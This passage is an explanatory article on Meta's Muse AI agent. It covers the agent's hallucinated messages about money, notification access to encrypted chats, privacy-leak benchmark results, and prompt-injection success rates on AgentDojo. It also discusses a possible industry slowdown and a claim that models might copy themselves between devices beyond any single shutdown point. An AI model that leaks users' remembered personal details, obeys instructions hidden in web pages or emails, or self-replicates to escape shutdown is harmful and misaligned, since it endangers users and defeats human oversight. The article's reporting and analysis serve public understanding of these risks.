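A member of Meta's AI division blamed the agent's random messages, often about money or security, on built-in prompts meant to get users talking again between sessions. Ma reports that the messages were hallucinations, so they did not expose anyone's real data. They could still cause harm, since someone who trusts an invented bank balance may spend money they don't have.

The Signal reminder probably came from a different source, the phone's notifications. Encryption protects a message on its way to the phone, but the phone then shows the text in a notification, which any app with access to notifications can read. One employee found that Muse had this access by default on Android. Meta's spokesperson said that Android users must opt in and that employees test different versions from the public's, so both accounts could be true. Even users who opted in may not have understood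 that access to notifications included their encrypted chats.

Meta had tried to address such worries in advance with Sheasha's (2026) *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, which set out to explain "how — and how much" people could trust the agent. Reece thought that no technical evidence would reassure many people, given Meta's history of privacy violations. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* warned that AI agents may behave unexpectedly once people give them a lot of personal data.

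### Why lasting memory raises the stakes

Meta plans to add Active Memory to the agent with Muse Wonder, which would give the agent more personal information that it could misuse. Meta tested the first Muse Spark for this risk with CIMemories, a benchmark built from fictional people with more than 100 personal details each. A home address, for example, is relevant to arranging a delivery but not to scheduling a team meeting. Muse Spark revealed 78.3% of the details at least once when it should have withheld them. Opus 4.6 revealed 82.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.9%, and GPT-5.4 5.1%.

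These are worst-case figures, because the testers sampled five answers for every task and counted a detail as revealed if it appeared in any of them. As with Muse Spark's pass@16 scores, a small chance on each attempt adds up over many attempts. With 50 independent answers, a leak rate of 3% per answer would produce a score of 78%. The model therefore looks more careful in any single message than its score suggests, but an agent that writes several messages a day would send 50 within weeks, and each one is another chance to reveal a detail it still remembers.

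Limiting leaks can also make a model less useful. Muse Spark shared 72.7% of the details that a task required, compared with 42.1% for GPT-5.4, so part of GPT-5.4's advantage came from sharing less overall. Gemini shared 58.1% and leaked far less than Muse Spark, which shows that a model can limit leaks and still be fairly useful. Wonder's result on MemoryBench, Meta's headline memory test for the model, would be more informative alongside a new score on a test like this one.

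Memory also makes deliberate attacks more valuable. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for an agent to follow. On AgentDojo, a test of such attacks, first attempts succeeded against Muse Spark 11.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 3.0% for its three main rivals. The Muse agent has a second agent, Sentinel, to block dangerous actions, so attacks on it may succeed much less often. But a successful attack could reveal far more if the agent has months of memories than if it starts each conversation afresh.

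### Does Meta's position end hopes of a slowdown?

Some people in AI safety want the leading developers to agree to slow down together, an approach called "pacing the frontier". OpenAI, Anthropic and others had argued for an industry-wide slowdown, according to Forlini. On the day Muse Wonder came out, Anthropic suggested that AI models might be able to copy themselves from device to device "within months", which could leave people with no single place to shut them off.

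Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown in his interview with the *Financial Times*. Forlini argued that his refusal could make a slowdown fail, because if one company keeps going, the others must speed up again or let it overtake them. This argument holds only if Meta is close enough to the leaders to threaten their lead and unwilling to join an agreement.

Meta is close enough to matter, but its distance from the leaders still gives them some room. Suppose Meta is g months behind, keeps improving at the leaders' normal speed, and the leaders slow to a fraction f of that speed. Meta would catch up after

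t = g / (1 − f)

months. If Meta were four months behind, the leaders could stop completely for four months or work at half speed for eight before it drew level. They might have longer, since they hold stronger models that they haven't released and Meta would have fewer new rival models to learn from. Meta's refusal therefore limits how long a slowdown could last, without making a short one pointless. Even a few months could be valuable if the developers used them to fix a known safety problem.

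Meta's progress has shortened that period, and this is the best part of Forlini's argument. When Llama 4 came out, the leaders could have ignored Meta's objections for much longer.

But other companies could also break an agreement. Forlini notes the view that developers in both the United States and China would have to take part. The Chinese company Moonshot already had a model slightly ahead of standard Muse Wonder in late October, so Meta's agreement would not solve the problem if Moonshot refused to slow down. The US government would have a stronger reason to pressure Meta if Chinese developers did agree.

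Zuckerberg's unwillingness to slow down is clearer, at least for now. Meta had spent tens of billions of dollars on catching up, and a pause would leave much of its new computing power underused. The companies calling for restraint have interests too, because a slowdown agreed today would help preserve their lead. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models within five weeks of Muse Wonder, so Meta's refusal was not the only thing keeping up the pace of development. Those releases are still consistent with wanting an agreement, since a company that stops alone mostly gives up its place.

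Zuckerberg's position could change if Meta took the lead, or if one of its models caused a serious accident. Meta has also accepted in principle that it should sometimes hold back, since its own framework bars it from continuing to develop a model with a critical risk until it has reduced that risk. This differs from pacing because Meta alone decides when the rule applies, and the rule covers one dangerous model at a time, regardless of what other companies are doing.

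Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, Meta and five other companies (Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

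These measures concern how the companies check their work and do not limit how fast anyone develops new models. Meta's participation is therefore compatible with Zuckerberg's opposition to a slowdown and is only weak evidence that he would accept one. It does show that Meta will join its rivals in making undemanding safety commitments when the government asks.

The auditors could still make a later agreement easier. Companies would be reluctant to slow down without knowing that their competitors were doing the same, and an auditor with access to training runs and safety tests could check. The standards should make it clearer, when they come out, how much access the auditors will get and how much they will be allowed to publish.
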